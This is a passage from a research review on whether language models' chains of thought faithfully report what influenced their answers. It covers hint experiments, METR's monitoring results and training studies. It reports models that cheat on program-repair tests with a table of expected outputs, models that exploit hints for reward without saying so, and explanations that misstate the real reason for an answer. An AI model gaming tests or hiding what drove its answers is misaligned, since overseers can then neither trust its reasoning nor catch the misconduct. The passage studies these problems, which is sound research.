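A user who reads one response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Distinguishing incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning is reasonable when the missing influences are minor, but in these experiments the missing influence was the one that changed the answer.

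### METR's reply

Models can follow most of these hints without working anything out. "The professor says B" already contains the answer, so the model can copy it whatever is in its reasoning. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR tested clues of varying complexity on questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

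This is a good argument against concluding from the hint experiments that reading a model's reasoning is useless. A model that has to decode a clue in several steps will probably write some of them down, and a monitor needs only enough steps to recognise what is happening. METR also used simple monitoring of this kind to catch models cheating in its own evaluations.

However, the result is about monitorability, and a monitor can detect a clue from text that is otherwise wrong or incomplete. The result also applies only where the model needs the text. A professor's opinion or a prejudice about the person a question describes can change an answer without any written steps.

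### The information-flow account

Jia, Benton and Easley's account, introduced in the opening section, judges reasoning by the path that information takes from the prompt to the answer. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Jia and colleagues set three requirements:

| Requirement | Definition | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low | A separate model sees only the reasoning, and they measure how uncertain it is about the answer |
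| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is close to zero | They block the answer's attention to the prompt and measure how much its probabilities change |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | They block the answer's attention to the reasoning and measure the same change |

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the separate model gives two answers equal probability, and about 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99%. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the prompt would still reveal about the answer to someone who already had the reasoning.

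A second kind of test for completeness and necessity measures how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the network's representation of each token, and compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's.

One check of these measures used GPQA questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the blocking test for necessity ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. The check is weak because it compares only two models, and ranking them at random would give the right order half the time.

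Meeting this account's requirements also doesn't establish the report claim. In the professor example, the text is sufficient because a reader can predict B from the argument. It may be complete, because deleting the professor's remark from the prompt might make no difference once the argument is there. It is necessary because replacing the argument changes the answer. The text can meet all three requirements without mentioning the professor. Jia and colleagues treat an unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness, but this holds only if the hint bypasses the text. Zaman and Srivastava's black squares influenced answers mainly through the text, and the models almost never mentioned them.

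The account is more convincing as a guide to training. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. They then kept the reward the same and changed only how training updated the network. In one version, only positions in the chain of thought contributed directly to the parameter updates, and the guessed number appeared in the reasoning much more often.

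In a second task, models had to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing a visible set of tests. They learned to cheat by using a table of the expected outputs. Ordinary training almost never produced reasoning that contained the table. Three of the four modified training methods often did, though the models still cheated. Whether the reasoning disclosed the cheating therefore depended on details of the training method that could not be inferred from the reward or the success rate.

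### Which steps look important

Even when the text contains the steps that determined an answer, a reader may not recognise them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by how much it changes the chance that the model will reach its eventual answer:

advantage = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

They estimated these probabilities by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

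In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect. Later it made a similar-looking remark, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and its chance of reaching its final, correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

About 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B without its long-reasoning mode were consequential. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text, and scored the models by how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. They also estimated the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. The best model without special training reached only about a ninth of that maximum on problems like those used for training. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of it when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right.

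The judges were language models, so people might do better or worse. The steps outside the 2% could still be useful, because advantage only identifies steps where the outcome was still open. A model that always tracks the cups correctly needs each line to produce the next, but every line would have an advantage of zero because the model was going to write the right arrangement anyway. The results suggest that readers are poor at finding the steps where the outcome was open, particularly in successful reasoning, even if every step does what it appears to.

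### Reasons given after the decision

Du and colleagues also tested how a hint affects these measurements. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, now in its long-reasoning mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Adding a remark that favoured the writer raised the rate at which the model sided with the writer from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

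The remark had evidently settled most answers before the reasoning began, so in these cases the commitment boundary lay at or near the start. If the reasoning then mentions the remark, it correctly states the reason for an answer it did not help produce. A hint experiment would classify that text as faithful and a truncation test would classify it as redundant, and both results would be correct because the two methods test different claims.

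Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide broader evidence that explanations can be informative whether or not they caused the answer. They used the same prediction score as Lewis-Lim and colleagues, which measures whether a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar cases. They randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction.

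Most of this help came from having a plausible reason for the answer, which didn't require any knowledge of the model's own workings. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from levels between 30% and 36%. This drop is the evidence that models can report something about themselves that an outsider would miss.

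Some explanations were also badly wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have decided both cases. The experiment doesn't test whether the principle had any effect on the first answer. Depending on the model, 6–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

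### Whether computation counts as evidence of faithfulness

The best evidence for the content claim, that different reasoning would lead to a different answer, comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing its intermediate results where a reader can see them. METR's result also supports part of the report claim, because the text the model needed to write also revealed the clue. But trust in the reasoning should depend on how many written steps the task requires, so the reasoning about the cups deserves more trust than the longer reasoning about Kyoto.

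Long reasoning that persists under a length penalty is more limited evidence. It supports the computation claim, that the model would answer differently without the extra forward passes. It supports the content claim only if filler would not work as well, and it is not evidence for or against the report claim.

One argument does apply to the report claim directly, which is that longer text has more room to mention what influenced it. Young cites an earlier study in which reasoning models disclosed a user's suggestion much more often than ordinary models did, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found more omissions under the tightest length penalty. The benefit seems to run out fairly soon, however. Mayne and colleagues found that making models reason harder improved their explanations only slightly. In the 12-model study, the three models with the longest reasoning were about as open as the three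 with the shortest:

| Model | Median reasoning length in tokens | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |

The first three average 68.7% and the last three 65.9%. These models differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison could hide a real effect of length. But Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader can't assume that the longer of two chains of thought is more open about what influenced the answer. The difference in length may arise because hints have the most influence on hard questions, which also take more text.

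Training is another reason to expect the report claim to fail where the other two hold, because rewarding correct answers gives a model no incentive to mention that it used a hint. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Jia and colleagues trained a model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when testing it. The model still became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed as training went on.

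In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure the efficiency of reasoning separately from its faithfulness. They map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure how much the model relies on each earlier step. Reasoning is less faithful the more the model relies on earlier text beyond that logical support, and less efficient the more it relies on steps that don't lead to the answer. A model can therefore follow many unnecessary steps and describe them accurately, or reach the answer directly while relying on something its stated logic leaves out.

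In experiments on mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but neither was consistently related to correctness. If that holds more widely, rewarding correct answers will do little to favour faithful over unfaithful reasoning, however much computation either uses.
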